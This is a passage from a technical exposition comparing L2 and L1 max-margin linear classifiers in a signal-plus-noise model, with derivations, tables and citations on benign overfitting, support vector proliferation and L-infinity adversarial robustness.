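The equations involve only the inner products of the vectors yᵢxᵢ. The first coordinate contributes a² to each of them, because yᵢ · ayᵢ = a for every point. The noise contributes about σ²D to the inner product of a point with itself. For two different points it contributes a random number with mean zero and standard deviation σ²√D, which is smaller by a factor of √D. The noise vectors of different points are therefore nearly orthogonal. If the small terms are dropped, all the equations look alike and all the multipliers are equal:

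α = 1/(na² + σ²D).

The weight on the first coordinate is then naα. The weight on a noise coordinate is α times a sum of n independent Gaussian numbers, so it is itself Gaussian with standard deviation ασ√n. The average absolute value of a Gaussian is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. Over D coordinates, the noise weights have an L1 norm of about √(2/π) ασ√n D. Since each training score is 1, dividing by the total L1 norm gives

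training radius ≈ (na² + σ²D) / (na + √(2/π) σ√n D).

The two terms in the numerator have different origins. The training score contains na²α from the signal and σ²Dα from the overlap between the point's noise and the copy of that noise stored in the weights. A fresh point has new noise, so it gets the first part but not the second. In place of the second it gets a Gaussian term with mean zero and standard deviation ασ²√(nD). The typical radius at a fresh point, meaning the median, is therefore

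test radius ≈ na² / (na + √(2/π) σ√n D).

The prediction is correct when the random term doesn't outweigh the signal. This gives

test accuracy ≈ Φ((a²/σ²)√(n/D)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. It follows from a general formula of Wang and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures*, who express the accuracy of any linear classifier on Gaussian classes as Φ of the mean score divided by its standard deviation.

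The error bound for the max-margin separator in *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (Cao, Gu and Belkin, 2021) is consistent with this result. Applied to this model with a vanishing amount of noise in the first coordinate, the bound decays exponentially in na⁴/(σ⁴(D + n)). When D is much larger than n, this quantity is the square of the argument of Φ up to a constant, which matches the decay of a Gaussian tail. The paper also proves a lower bound of the same form. Its theorem requires D to exceed an unspecified multiple of n², whereas the direct calculation requires only that all points are support vectors.

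### When every point is a support vector

The derivation assumed that all the multipliers are positive. The signal doesn't affect whether they are, because it adds the same amount, a² times the sum of the multipliers, to every training score. The noise must therefore contribute the same remainder at every point, so the multipliers are a positive multiple of the ones that pure noise would produce.

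Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu (2021) found the exact threshold for pure Gaussian noise with fixed labels in *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features*. As n grows, the probability that every point is a support vector tends to 1 if D stays above 2n log n by any fixed percentage, and to 0 if D stays below it by any fixed percentage. For n = 100, the threshold is about 920.

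A rough calculation shows when all the multipliers stay positive. The inner products between different points make each multiplier deviate from the average by a relative amount of about √(n/D), with an approximately Gaussian distribution. The lowest of n Gaussian numbers is typically about √(2 log n) standard deviations below the mean, so the lowest multiplier stays positive when √(2 log n) · √(n/D) < 1, or equivalently when D > 2n log n.

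The phenomenon was a surprise because textbooks present the support vectors as a small subset of the training data. *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* (2020) traces the discovery to plots of separators for one-dimensional data expanded into many Fourier features. In *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions*, Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu (2020) proved for a broad class of inputs that a dimension of order n log n is enough for every training point to become a support vector, even when every label is correct. Wang and Thrampoulidis extended the result to two Gaussian classes, with an extra condition that limits the noise along the direction of the signal. Here that noise is zero, so the condition is automatically satisfied.

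Below the threshold, the formulas gradually become less accurate. Hsu and colleagues cite an older calculation by Buhot and Gordon of the fraction of isotropic Gaussian inputs that are support vectors in a separable problem. For 100 points in 500 dimensions, well below the threshold, the calculation gives about 97%.

With n = 100 and D = 10,000, the individual multipliers vary by about 10%, so they are only loosely "nearly equal". The radii and the accuracy depend on sums over all the points, where most of this variation cancels, leaving an error of about n/D, or 1%. Replacing D with D − n + 1 in the accuracy formula removes most of its remaining error. The estimate of the noise weights' L1 norm is even more accurate. Rotating the noise coordinates leaves all the inner products unchanged, so the noise weights point in a uniformly random direction, and in 10,000 dimensions the ratio of a random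 direction's L1 norm to its L2 norm varies by only about 0.3%.

These results depend little on the noise being Gaussian. Ardeshir and colleagues tested six noise distributions, some discrete and some with heavier tails, running 400 trials for each combination of distribution, n and D. They saw the same threshold for every distribution. In *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification*, Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025) drop the requirement that the noise vectors have similar lengths and keep only near-orthogonality. Each multiplier is then inversely proportional to the squared length of the point's noise vector, so the noisiest points get the least weight.

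### What the noise is worth in each norm

The L2 max-margin separator puts weight on the noisy coordinates, even though the clean one predicts the label perfectly, because the noise increases the margin on the training points.

Add up the vectors yᵢzᵢ, where zᵢ is the noise in training point i. The sum has Euclidean length of about σ√(nD), and used as a weight vector it gives every training point a score of about σ²D. Per unit of Euclidean length, that is a score of σ√(D/n), compared with a for the first coordinate. The two directions are at right angles, so the best combination has a Euclidean margin of

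√(a² + σ²D/n).

With n = 100, D = 10,000, a = 1 and σ = 0.1, the clean coordinate and the noisy coordinates as a group each contribute 1, and the combined margin is √2. The L2 separator's L2 radius on the training set is therefore 41% larger than that of e1.

The score per unit of norm is very different in the L1 norm, which determines how much an L-infinity attack can lower the score. The first coordinate still provides *a* per unit. The noise direction has an L1 norm of about 0.80σ√n D, so it provides only 1.25σ/√n. In the same example, the first coordinate provides 1 and the noise direction 0.0125. Minimising the L2 norm splits the margin evenly between the two, even though the noise direction is eighty times less useful against an L-infinity attack.

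To see how bad this can get, let t = a√n/σ. Dividing e1's radius by the L2 separator's training radius gives a loss factor of

(t² + 0.80 tD) / (t² + D).

The loss is largest near t = √D (more precisely, at t ≈ √D + 1.25). At t = √D, it equals (1 + 0.80√D)/2, or about 0.4√D. The loss cannot exceed √d on any data set, so this simple model reaches about 40% of the worst possible value.

The condition t = √D means that signal and noise provide the same Euclidean margin. When the noise is weaker, the separator puts too little weight on it to matter much. When the noise is stronger, the separator relies on it almost entirely, but each training point also becomes harder to push across the boundary as σ grows, and the training radius approaches 1.25σ/√n. At the worst point, σ = a√(n/D) and the accuracy formula gives Φ(√(D/n)), so the separator that loses the most training radius is also extremely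 accurate when D is much larger than n.

### Two cases, and the range between them

The table uses n = 100, D = 10,000 and a = 1, so e1 has radius 1 and classifies every point correctly. The last column gives the accuracy on new points when an attacker can move every coordinate by 0.02.

| σ | Training radius | Median test radius | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.11 | almost 1 | almost 1 |
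| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.012 | almost 1 | almost 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.031 | 0.0062 | 99% | almost 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.042 | 0.0042 | 87% | almost 0 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.0013 | 54% | 7% |

At σ = 0.1, α is 1/200. The weight on the first coordinate is 0.5, and the weights on the noise coordinates have a standard deviation of only 0.005. But there are 10,000 noise coordinates, so the absolute values of their weights add up to about 39.9, and the L1 norm of the full weight vector is 40.4. A fresh point has a mean score of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, so the clean accuracy is Φ(10) and errors are extremely rare. An attack of size 0.02 lowers every score by 0.81. This moves the mean to −0.31, more than six standard deviations below zero, and the classifier is wrong on almost every input.

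Accuracy drops abruptly as ε grows, from 97% at ε = 0.01 to 50% at 0.0124 and below 2% at 0.015. A change of 0.0124 is an eighth of the standard deviation of the noise already in each coordinate.

At σ = 1, the training radius is five times larger than at σ = 0.1, and someone who measured only that would conclude that the classifier had become more robust. In fact it has nearly stopped using the signal, which supplies about 1% of each training score. The other 99% comes from the point's own noise. On fresh points the separator is right 54% of the time, hardly better than a coin flip. It is a poor example of an accurate classifier that happens to be fragile, because it is inaccurate as well. (The 7% in the last column isn't a sign of robustness either. The scores vary so widely that a few land far from zero by luck.)

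The interesting range is in between. Call the separator accurate if it is right on at least 99% of fresh points, and fragile if its median test radius is at most a tenth of e1's. The first condition caps σ and the second puts a floor under it:

11.3 a√n/D ≤ σ ≤ 0.66 a(n/D)^(1/4).

For the values in the table, σ can range from 0.011 to 0.21. The thresholds of 99% and a tenth are arbitrary, but changing them affects only the constants. Adding noise coordinates widens the range in relative terms, because the lower end falls like 1/D and the upper end only like D^(−1/4). With a million noise coordinates and the same 100 training points, the range is about 0.00011 to 0.066, a factor of nearly 600.

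The first coordinate is perfectly clean here to keep the example simple. If it also had noise with standard deviation 0.1, the argument of Φ in the second row would drop from 10 to about 7, and the error rate would still be negligible.

### Early stopping

In this model, stopping gradient descent early doesn't avoid the problem. Gradient descent takes a very long time to reach the L2 max-margin separator, but its first step already points in nearly the same direction.

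All training points count equally in that step from zero weights, and they count nearly equally in the max-margin separator here. When σ = 0.1, the angle between the two weight vectors is about 4 degrees. The median test radius after one step is 0.012 and the clean accuracy is Φ(10), the same as in the limit. The rest of training equalises the scores of the training points, which raises the training radius from about 0.022 to 0.025 but does not help on fresh inputs.

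This isn't special to the first step. Take any weights of the form c₁y₁x₁ + … + cₙyₙxₙ, let C be the sum of the coefficients, and let ‖c‖₂ be their Euclidean length. The weight on the first coordinate is aC. The noise weights have an L1 norm of about 0.80σD‖c‖₂, provided that the coefficients depend on the noise only through inner products, as they do in gradient descent. The median test radius is then

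a²C / (aC + 0.80σD‖c‖₂).

The radius depends only on C/‖c‖₂ and increases with it. By Cauchy–Schwarz, this ratio is at most √n, with equality when all the coefficients are equal. Setting the ratio to √n gives the test radius of the max-margin separator. So however many steps gradient descent takes, it can exceed that radius by at most the error in the near-orthogonality approximation, which is about 10% here. The same limit applies to an L2 penalty of any strength and to the soft-margin support vector machine, since both also produce combinations of the training inputs. Such combinations can't come close to e1 because the n noise vectors are nearly orthogonal and so don't cancel.

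Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) show in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* that ridge regularization, an L2 penalty on the weights, improves robustness even when every label is correct. Early stopping also improves it in their experiments. Differences between their setting and this one explain why they seem to reach the opposite conclusion.

Their first result concerns regression, with isotropic Gaussian inputs and L2 attacks that leave the true output unchanged. They split the error into a part along the true weight vector and a part orthogonal to it. The attack makes the orthogonal part count for more, and a ridge penalty shrinks that part faster than it increases the other. But when there are many more coordinates than points, the penalty mostly scales down the whole weight vector. In regression, smaller weights mean smaller predictions and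 less sensitivity. This benefit doesn't carry over to classification, because a classifier's predictions and radii don't depend on the scale of its weights.

Donhauser and colleagues' second result does concern classification, with e1 as the true weight vector. With 1,000 training points and 8,000 coordinates, a ridge penalty or early stopping lowered both the clean error and the error under L-infinity attack. However, they trained these classifiers on perturbed inputs, with ε = 0.1. The worst perturbation adds a term containing sign(w) to each gradient step, and that term is not a combination of training inputs, so the limit above does not apply. They conjecture that the penalty helps by lowering the ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm, and in their simulations this ratio closely tracked the error under attack. Their theorem predicts the benefit but doesn't establish this explanation.

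### Harmless interpolation that an attacker can exploit

Statisticians call overfitting benign when a model fits noisy training data perfectly and still predicts fresh data about as well as possible. The L2 separator does this at σ = 0.1. It gives all the training points the same score, half of which comes from memorised noise, and still makes practically no errors on fresh points. The memorised noise is harmless there because the separator multiplies a fresh input's noise by 10,000 tiny weights with random signs, and the products cancel, but an attacker can choose the sign of each coordinate's perturbation so that the products add up.

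Hao and Zhang (2024) proved a similar result for linear regression in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*. They studied the weight vector with the smallest L2 norm that fits every noisy training output exactly. In the benign regime, its ordinary prediction error tends to zero as n grows, but its error under an L2 attack of any fixed size tends to infinity, even though the true weights are robust to such attacks.

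The mechanism is similar to the one above. The inputs have many low-variance directions, with total variance T. The parts of the training inputs in those directions are nearly orthogonal, each with squared length of about T. To reproduce output errors with standard deviation s at n points, the weights need an extra component with squared length of about ns²/T. This squared length grows without limit if s² is large compared with T/n, and the damage from an L2 attack is proportional to the length of the weights. The extra component barely changes the output on a fresh input, because the input's variance is spread over so many directions.

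Hao and Zhang also prove that, under further conditions, any ridge penalty that keeps the ordinary error within a constant factor of its unpenalised value leaves the error under attack unbounded. They note that if the variances or the true weights fall off quickly, a model that keeps only the first few directions can be both accurate and robust, although a practitioner may not know how many to keep. In the signal-plus-noise model, that truncated model is e1.

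They attribute the fragility to errors in the training outputs that the model fits. They remark that without such errors, the fitted weights are the projection of the true weights onto the span of the training inputs, and so are always robust. This holds for the L2 attacks they study, because projection never increases the L2 norm, but not for L-infinity attacks, because projection can increase the L1 norm. The signal-plus-noise model is a counterexample in which all the labels are correct. When every point is a support vector, the L2 separator is the weight vector with the smallest L2 norm that reproduces the labels exactly, so it is the projection of e1/a. For σ = 0.1 and a = 1, the projection reduces the L2 norm from 1 to 0.71 and increases the L1 norm from 1 to 40.

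Ribeiro and Schön describe the same pattern for regression with independent features of equal variance. As the number of features grows, the L2 norm of the minimum-norm solution falls, but its L1 norm does not. Extra features therefore made their models more robust to L2 attacks and less robust to L-infinity attacks. In the signal-plus-noise model with σ fixed, the L1 norm levels off at about 0.80√n/σ as D grows, while the weight on the signal goes to zero.

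Fitted label errors and fitted input noise are thus two separate sources of fragility, and the model can show both. Suppose a fraction f of the training labels is flipped. The multipliers then take two values, proportional to 1 − q for correct labels and 1 + q for flipped ones, where

q = (1 − 2f)na²/(na² + σ²D).

The flipped points get the larger multipliers because the weights must overcome the signal at those points. With n = 100, D = 10,000 and a = 1 as before, the median radii on fresh points with correct labels are as follows.

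| σ | Flipped training labels | L2 radius | L-infinity radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | none | 0.71 | 0.012 |
| 0.1 | 10 of 100 | 0.49 | 0.0069 |
| 0.01 | none | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 10 of 100 | 0.13 | 0.0017 |

Clean accuracy is practically 1 in all four rows. At σ = 0.1, fitting input noise makes the L-infinity radius 81 times smaller than that of e1, and fitting the flipped labels makes it another 1.8 times smaller. At σ = 0.01, the input noise shrinks the radius by a factor of only 9, but the flipped labels shrink it by a further factor of 67. With so little noise available, the separator needs large noise weights to override the signal at the ten flipped points, just as ns²/T grows when T is small. The L2 results are consistent with Hao and Zhang's account. With correct labels, the L2 radius on fresh points is at least 0.71, and it drops sharply only when there are label errors to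 fit and little input noise to fit them with.

Label errors can also reduce robustness in another way when inputs are dense enough to have close neighbours. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (Peng and Yang, 2026) considers every method, linear or not, that fits noisy outputs exactly in a fixed number of dimensions. An attacker can move a fresh input onto a nearby training point, where the fitted function must reproduce that point's error. A larger sample puts more training points within reach, which increases the worst error among them and can make an exact fit less robust. This doesn't explain the fragility of the L2 separator. At σ = 0.1, two inputs typically differ by about 0.11 in each noise coordinate, and changes of 0.0124 are enough to cross the boundary without bringing the input near any training point.

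However, a classifier can fit its training data exactly and still be robust. In the model with correct labels, e1 also gives every training point the same score, and its radius is as large as the signal allows. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) prove in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* that adversarially trained linear classifiers can fit data with some wrong labels and still come close to the best possible error, both with and without an attack, if the perturbations are moderate. Hao and Zhang consider this consistent with their own theorem, because it applies when the noise level is low.

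## When does the L1 max-margin separator ignore the noise?

In the signal-plus-noise model, gradient descent never gets near the single-coordinate separator e1. Maximising the L1 margin looks like the obvious way to find e1, because minimising an L1 norm tends to leave most weights at zero. Zhu, Rosset and colleagues argued in *1-norm Support Vector Machines* that the L1 version may have an advantage over the L2 version, especially when there are redundant noise features.

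However, maximising the L1 margin may not find a sparse, robust separator even when one exists, because another separator may have a larger margin on the training points by fitting their noise. Whether this happens depends on the strength of the signal, the number of training points and, less obviously, how close those points come to the boundary.

### An upper limit on every L1 margin

We can write the L1 problem as a linear program by setting w = p − q, where p and q have no negative entries, and minimising the sum of their entries while keeping every training score at 1 or more. Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. Here the dual's variables are weights on the training points instead of the coordinates.

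Give training point i a weight cᵢ ≥ 0, with the weights adding up to 1, and let v = c₁y₁x₁ + … + cₙyₙxₙ. Then for any w with an L1 norm of 1,

smallest training score ≤ c₁y₁ w·x₁ + … + cₙyₙ w·xₙ = w·v ≤ ‖v‖∞.

The first inequality holds because an average is never below its smallest term, and the second because the L1 and L-infinity norms are dual. Every choice of weights therefore gives a limit that no separator's L1 margin can exceed. Linear programming duality adds that the lowest such limit is attained:

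largest L1 margin = the smallest L-infinity norm of any weighted average of the vectors yᵢxᵢ.

*AdaBoost and robust one-bit compressed sensing* (Chinot, Kuchelmeister and colleagues, 2022) derives the dual in this form. The dual gives a quick way to prove that a separator is optimal, by finding one set of weights, called a certificate, whose limit equals the separator's margin.

### A certificate for e1

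In the signal-plus-noise model, the first entry of yᵢxᵢ equals a for every training point, so e1 has margin a, and the first entry of v equals a for any weights. The other entries of v are weighted averages of noise. So e1 is optimal exactly when some choice of weights keeps all of these averages between −a and a.

Equal weights are the natural first try. Let gⱼ be the plain average of yᵢxᵢⱼ over the training points, for noise coordinate j. If |gⱼ| < a for every noise coordinate, then e1 is optimal, and no other separator ties with it. To see this, suppose that w has an L1 norm of 1 and a margin of at least a. Its average training score is then also at least a, so

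a ≤ aw₁ + Σ wⱼgⱼ ≤ a|w₁| + Σ |wⱼ||gⱼ|,

where the sums run over the noise coordinates. If any noise weight were nonzero, the right-hand side would be strictly less than a(|w₁| + Σ|wⱼ|), which equals a. That is a contradiction, so all the noise weights are zero and w = e1.

Each gⱼ is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ/√n, so the probability that |gⱼ| reaches a is at most 2e^(−na²/(2σ²)). Adding this up over D coordinates shows that e1 is the unique L1 max-margin separator with probability at least 1 − δ whenever

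a > σ√(2 log(2D/δ)/n).

Take n = 100, D = 10,000 and a = 1 again, with δ = 0.01. The right-hand side is 0.054 for σ = 0.1 and 0.54 for σ = 1, so the condition holds in both cases. At σ = 1 the signal is ten times the standard deviation of a noise average, and the probability of failure is below 10⁻¹⁷. The L1 separator classifies every fresh point correctly, with a radius of 1, while the Euclidean separator trained on the same 100 points is close to chance.

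The condition also gives the number of training points needed, 2(σ/a)² log(2D/δ). With σ = a, 30 points are enough for 10,000 noise coordinates and 39 for a million. The Euclidean separator's accuracy depends on n/D, so n must grow in proportion to D.

Under the same condition, coordinate descent finds e1 on its first step. When the weights start at zero, the first gradient is proportional to the plain average (a, g₁, …, g_D), whose largest entry is a, the signal coordinate. After that step all training points still have equal scores, so the gradient keeps its direction and coordinate descent never changes another weight.

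### When the signal is too weak

Suppose a separator has an L1 norm of 1 and puts a share s of it on the signal coordinate. The signal adds exactly sa to every training score. The noise coordinates can add at most (1 − s)γ to the lowest one, where γ is the largest L1 margin they can achieve on their own. The best margin for a given s is therefore

sa + (1 − s)γ.

This is linear in s, so its maximum is at one end of the range. The L1 separator is therefore e1 if a is larger than γ, and gives the signal coordinate no weight if a is smaller than γ. The L2 separator always combines the two sources.

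The plain average shows that γ is at most about σ√(2 log(2D)/n). A compressed sensing bound used by Chinot and colleagues shows that γ is at least a constant times σ√(log(D/n)/n) when D is much larger than n but not exponentially large. The certificate from equal weights is therefore not far from the true threshold. For n = 100 and D = 10,000, a numerical calculation based on a standard comparison theorem for Gaussian matrices gives γ ≈ 0.29σ, so with a = 1 the switch comes at σ ≈ 3.5.

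| σ | L1 training radius | L1 accuracy | L2 training radius | L2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 100% | 0.025 | almost 100% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.13 | 54% |
| 5 | 1.4 | 50% | 0.63 | 50% |

At σ = 5, the L1 separator has a training radius of 1.4, which is larger than e1's radius of 1, as the theory predicts. On fresh points, the L1 separator does no better than chance, while e1 classifies every point correctly and keeps its radius of 1. The L1 separator is also sparse, with just under 100 nonzero weights out of 10,001, so sparsity alone doesn't show that a method has found the signal.

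### Several clean coordinates, or one that is not quite clean

Now let k coordinates all equal ay. The certificate still works because v has the entry a in each of those k positions and smaller entries elsewhere. The noise weights must again be zero, and the k clean coordinates can share the total weight in any proportion because they are identical.

These solutions all have the same L-infinity radius, a, on both training points and fresh points. Putting all the weight on one coordinate gives an L2 radius of a, while splitting it evenly gives a√k. An even split also copes better if one of the coordinates later stops carrying the signal. Which solution is returned depends on the solver. According to Zhu and Zou, one drawback of the L1 support vector machine is that it tends to keep only a few of several highly correlated variables.

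If the clean coordinates differ in strength, the tie disappears. For example, when one equals y and another equals 0.9y, the certificate implies that the second coordinate gets zero weight, even though it predicts the label perfectly.

A signal coordinate with some noise of its own is a more serious change, because e1 is then almost never exactly optimal. Its margin is set by the single training point with the weakest signal, and a little weight on noise coordinates can raise that point's score. How much weight can go there? Let A be the average of yᵢxᵢ₁ over the training points, m its smallest value, and G the largest absolute value of the noise averages gⱼ. If the L1 separator puts a share r of its L1 norm on the noise, its average score is at most (1 − r)A + rG. Its smallest score is at least m, because e1 achieves m. So if A is larger than G,

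r ≤ (A − m)/(A − G).

In the original model, the average signal A equals the weakest signal m, so the L1 separator puts none of its L1 norm on noise. Suppose instead that the first coordinate has noise with standard deviation 0.1, like the others, and keep a = 1 and n = 100. The weakest signal among the 100 points is then about 0.25 below the average, and the largest noise average is about 0.04. The share of the L1 norm on noise is therefore at most about 26%, which leaves a median radius of at least about 0.74 on fresh points. The Euclidean separator's share is about 99% here. The L1 separator can thus keep most of its weight on the signal even when that coordinate is noisy, but only if the weakest signal in the training set is close to the average.

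### Points close to the boundary

That requirement fails in the standard Gaussian model of sparse classification. All d coordinates are independent Gaussians with variance 1. The true weight vector w* has Euclidean length 1 and only s nonzero entries, and the label is always the sign of w*·x. For example, if w* = e1, the label is the sign of the first coordinate.

The signal yx₁ is then |x₁|, which averages 0.80, but its smallest value among n training points is about 1.25/n. With 100 training points, the margin of e1 is about 0.01. The L1 separator can get a much larger margin by fitting noise at the few points near the boundary.

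Chinot and colleagues construct such a separator to bound the margin from below. They start from w* and add a correction that pushes every training point closer than some distance t out to distance t. About 0.8tn points need the push. Because there are many more coordinates than points, the correction is cheap, with an L1 norm of order t√(tn) up to logarithms. The best choice of t balances this cost against the margin gained, and gives a margin of order

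(n‖w*‖₁)^(−1/3),

again up to logarithms. They also use the dual to show that this order is essentially the best possible when the nonzero entries of w* have similar sizes. The proof puts equal weights on the m training points nearest the boundary. For w* = e1, the signal entry of v is then of order m/n and the largest noise entry of order 1/√m. A larger m averages out more noise but brings in points with a stronger signal, and the two entries balance when m is about n^(2/3). In the signal-plus-noise model, averaging over all n points costs nothing.

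Chinot and colleagues prove that the L1 separator misclassifies a fraction of new points of order at most (s/n)^(1/3), up to logarithmic factors. The bound holds even if a small number of labels are wrong and an adversary chooses which ones. It also holds for heavy-tailed Student-t coordinates with enough degrees of freedom. In their simulations, the error fell faster when all labels were correct, but they left open whether exact sparsity improves the rate in that case.

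It doesn't, as Stojanovic, Donhauser and Yang (2024), in *Tight bounds for maximum ℓ1-margin classifiers*, proved with matching upper and lower bounds. If w* is sparse enough and d is large but not exponentially so, the error is of order

(‖w*‖₁²/n)^(1/3)

up to logarithms. That is the rate already known for any w* of the same L1 norm, sparse or not. Eight times as many training points only halve the error. Other methods that limit the L1 norm reach rates of order s log d/√n, and the best possible rate is of order s log d/n. The lower bound covers every separator whose L1 margin is close to the largest, so solving the problem slightly inexactly is no cure.

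Stojanovic and colleagues explain the slow rate by overfitting to points near the boundary. (They put the margin of w* at order 1/√n. The smallest of n absolute Gaussian values is of order 1/n, which makes the gap they describe even wider.)

Although the L1 max-margin separator does not adapt to sparsity, its error still goes to zero as n grows, even if d is far larger than n. The Euclidean separator's error does not on these data. The L1 separator also keeps much of its robustness. Suppose it contains ν times w*. Without the noise coordinates, roughly 0.8n/ν training points would then have scores below 1, and using those coordinates to fit them adds an L1 norm proportional to √(n/ν). The separator therefore minimises ν‖w*‖₁ + C√(n/ν), where C varies only logarithmically. At the minimum, the second term is twice the first, so two thirds of the L1 norm goes to noise, but for large n nearly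 all the Euclidean length is still in the direction of w*. A typical fresh point therefore has about a third of the L-infinity radius that w* would give it.

The approximate values in the L1 row below come from numerically solving the reduced optimisation problem in Stojanovic and colleagues' proof for n = 100, d = 10,000 and w* = e1. The other two rows come from direct calculation.

| Classifier | Training radius | Accuracy | Median test radius |
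|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | 0.01 | 100% | 0.67 |
| L1 max-margin | 0.37 | 90% | 0.24 |
| L2 max-margin | 0.13 | 52–53% | 0.0008 |

The L1 separator's training radius is more than thirty times that of e1, but its median test radius is only about a third of e1's. Choosing between them by training radius alone would therefore pick the wrong classifier. Both of the L1 separator's radii are still far larger than the Euclidean separator's.

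Whether the L1 separator ignores the noise depends on the gap between the points and the true boundary, not on the noise being Gaussian. To see this, replace every Gaussian coordinate with a fair coin flip between +1 and −1. The coordinates are still independent with mean zero and variance 1, and the label is still the first coordinate, but every point is now at distance 1 from the true boundary. By the certificate, e1 is the unique solution unless some other coordinate agrees with the label at every training point, or disagrees at every one. With 10,000 other coordinates and only 21 training points, that happens less than 1% of the time, so the L1 separator almost always recovers e1 exactly. With Gaussian coordinates, which have the same means and covariances, it still makes errors on about 10% of fresh points after training on 100.

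### Wrong labels

With a wrong label in the training set, e1 no longer separates the data, and every separator has to fit some noise. If 10 of the 100 labels are flipped in the signal-plus-noise model with σ = 0.1, the signal lowers the score at each flipped point by aw₁, so the noise coordinates have to raise it by more than that. The largest average of any noise coordinate over these ten points is about 0.13, so a separator with an L1 norm of 1 must satisfy 0.13(1 − w₁) > w₁, which limits w₁ to about 0.11. The median radius on correctly labelled fresh points is therefore at most 0.11, compared with 1 before the flips. The same flips reduce the Euclidean separator's median radius to 0.0069.

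In the Gaussian model with a constant fraction of random label errors, Stojanovic and colleagues show that the L1 separator's error shrinks like 1/√log(d/n). Adding irrelevant coordinates reduces the error because it lets the separator fit the wrong labels with a smaller increase in L1 norm. But the improvement is extremely slow, and going from 10 to 10,000 coordinates per training point only halves the error.

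Much of the evidence for L1 methods comes from fits that stop short of the maximum margin. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, proved that logistic regression with an L1 constraint needs a number of training examples that grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant coordinates. That method chooses the strength of the constraint on held-out data and need not fit every training label. In Ng's experiments with one relevant coordinate and 100 examples, the L1 version's error stayed low up to 1,000 coordinates, while the L2 version's rose towards 50%. Stopping early may have a similar effect. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie (2004), in *Boosting as a Regularized Path to a Maximum Margin Classifier*, showed that boosting approximately minimises its loss under an L1 constraint that loosens as it runs. Stojanovic and colleagues leave open whether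 early-stopped coordinate descent achieves the faster rates.

### Why gradient descent cannot find the axis

Gradient descent from zero weights changes w by adding multiples of the training inputs, and the multiples depend only on the current scores. If we rotate the training and test inputs together, every update rotates with them, and all the scores stay the same. A method is rotation invariant if such a rotation never changes its predictions. A rotation-invariant method treats the coordinate axes like any other directions, so it has no bias toward a weight vector with one nonzero entry over a rotated copy with 10,000 nonzero entries.

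Ng showed that for any rotation-invariant method, there is a problem in which one coordinate alone determines the label, yet the method needs a number of examples at least proportional to the number of coordinates divided by the target error rate. Rotation-invariant methods include the perceptron, support vector machines with the usual kernels, and logistic regression with an L2 penalty. Support vector machines still have a good record in very high dimensions. Ng explains that this is consistent with the result because their guarantees depend on the margin relative to the diameter of the data, and irrelevant coordinates increase the diameter but not the margin.

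Neural networks can also belong to the class. *A case where a spindly two-layer linear network whips any neural network* (2020) points out that training a network with a fully connected input layer by gradient descent is rotation invariant if that layer's initial weights are zero or have a rotationally symmetric distribution.

*Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) shows that if the outputs contain noise, rotation-invariant methods remain suboptimal even with at least as many examples as coordinates. In linear regression without noise, the handicap vanishes at that point because the equations then determine the weights.

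*Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends this to classification. The inputs are standard Gaussian, and a logistic model with an s-sparse weight vector w* gives the probability of each label. If training used those probabilities as targets, minimising the loss would recover w* exactly. When training uses labels sampled from the probabilities, every rotation-invariant method has an excess risk (its expected logistic loss minus that of w*) of order at least (d − 1)/n, even with early stopping.

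The proof uses the fact that a rotation-invariant method does equally well on average whether the target is w* or any rotation of it. Such a method can therefore do no better than the best predictor for a target drawn uniformly from the unit sphere. After n examples, the target is still uncertain in d − 1 directions, and each adds excess risk of order 1/n.

Gradient descent avoids the lower bound if we write each weight as a product, wⱼ = uⱼvⱼ, start all the factors at the same small value, and run the descent on the factors. Each weight then changes at a rate proportional to its size. The weights on informative coordinates grow large while the others are still close to zero, and stopping at a time of order log d preserves this gap. Ghosh and colleagues give an upper bound of order s log d/n for this method. Their theorem also contains a term that does not shrink with n, about 0.03 in squared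 distance from w*, so the rate describes only the error due to sampling. In an experiment with 50 coordinates, 5 of them informative, and 1,000 examples, the method reached a lower validation error than ordinary gradient descent when both stopped early.

These bounds concern excess risk, not robustness, and the data are almost never separable, so there is almost never a max-margin separator to compare. But in the signal-plus-noise model, rotation invariance limits the L-infinity radius directly. Suppose a deterministic, rotation-invariant method produces a linear classifier from fewer training points than coordinates. Some rotations leave every training input fixed and rotate the directions perpendicular to them. The weight vector must stay the same under these rotations, so it has no perpendicular part and is a linear combination of the training inputs. Rotation invariance also means that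 the coefficients can depend on the inputs only through their inner products.

The limit derived earlier for early-stopped gradient descent rests on those conditions. At σ = 0.1, no method that meets them can have a median test radius more than about 10% above the Euclidean separator's 0.012. This includes methods that first reduce the data to their leading principal components. The leading component of the true distribution is the signal axis, but the one estimated from 100 training points is a combination of those points, so it includes their noise.

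## What changes if the many coordinates are weakly informative instead of pure noise?

In the signal-plus-noise model, a classifier can ignore the noise coordinates without losing any information about the class. In many real inputs, however, useful information is spread across weakly informative coordinates. A single pixel may be very slightly brighter in one class of image than in the other, and thousands of such pixels together may identify the class almost perfectly, so a classifier that ignores them loses useful information.

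*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard example. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first coordinate equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d coordinates are independent Gaussians with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

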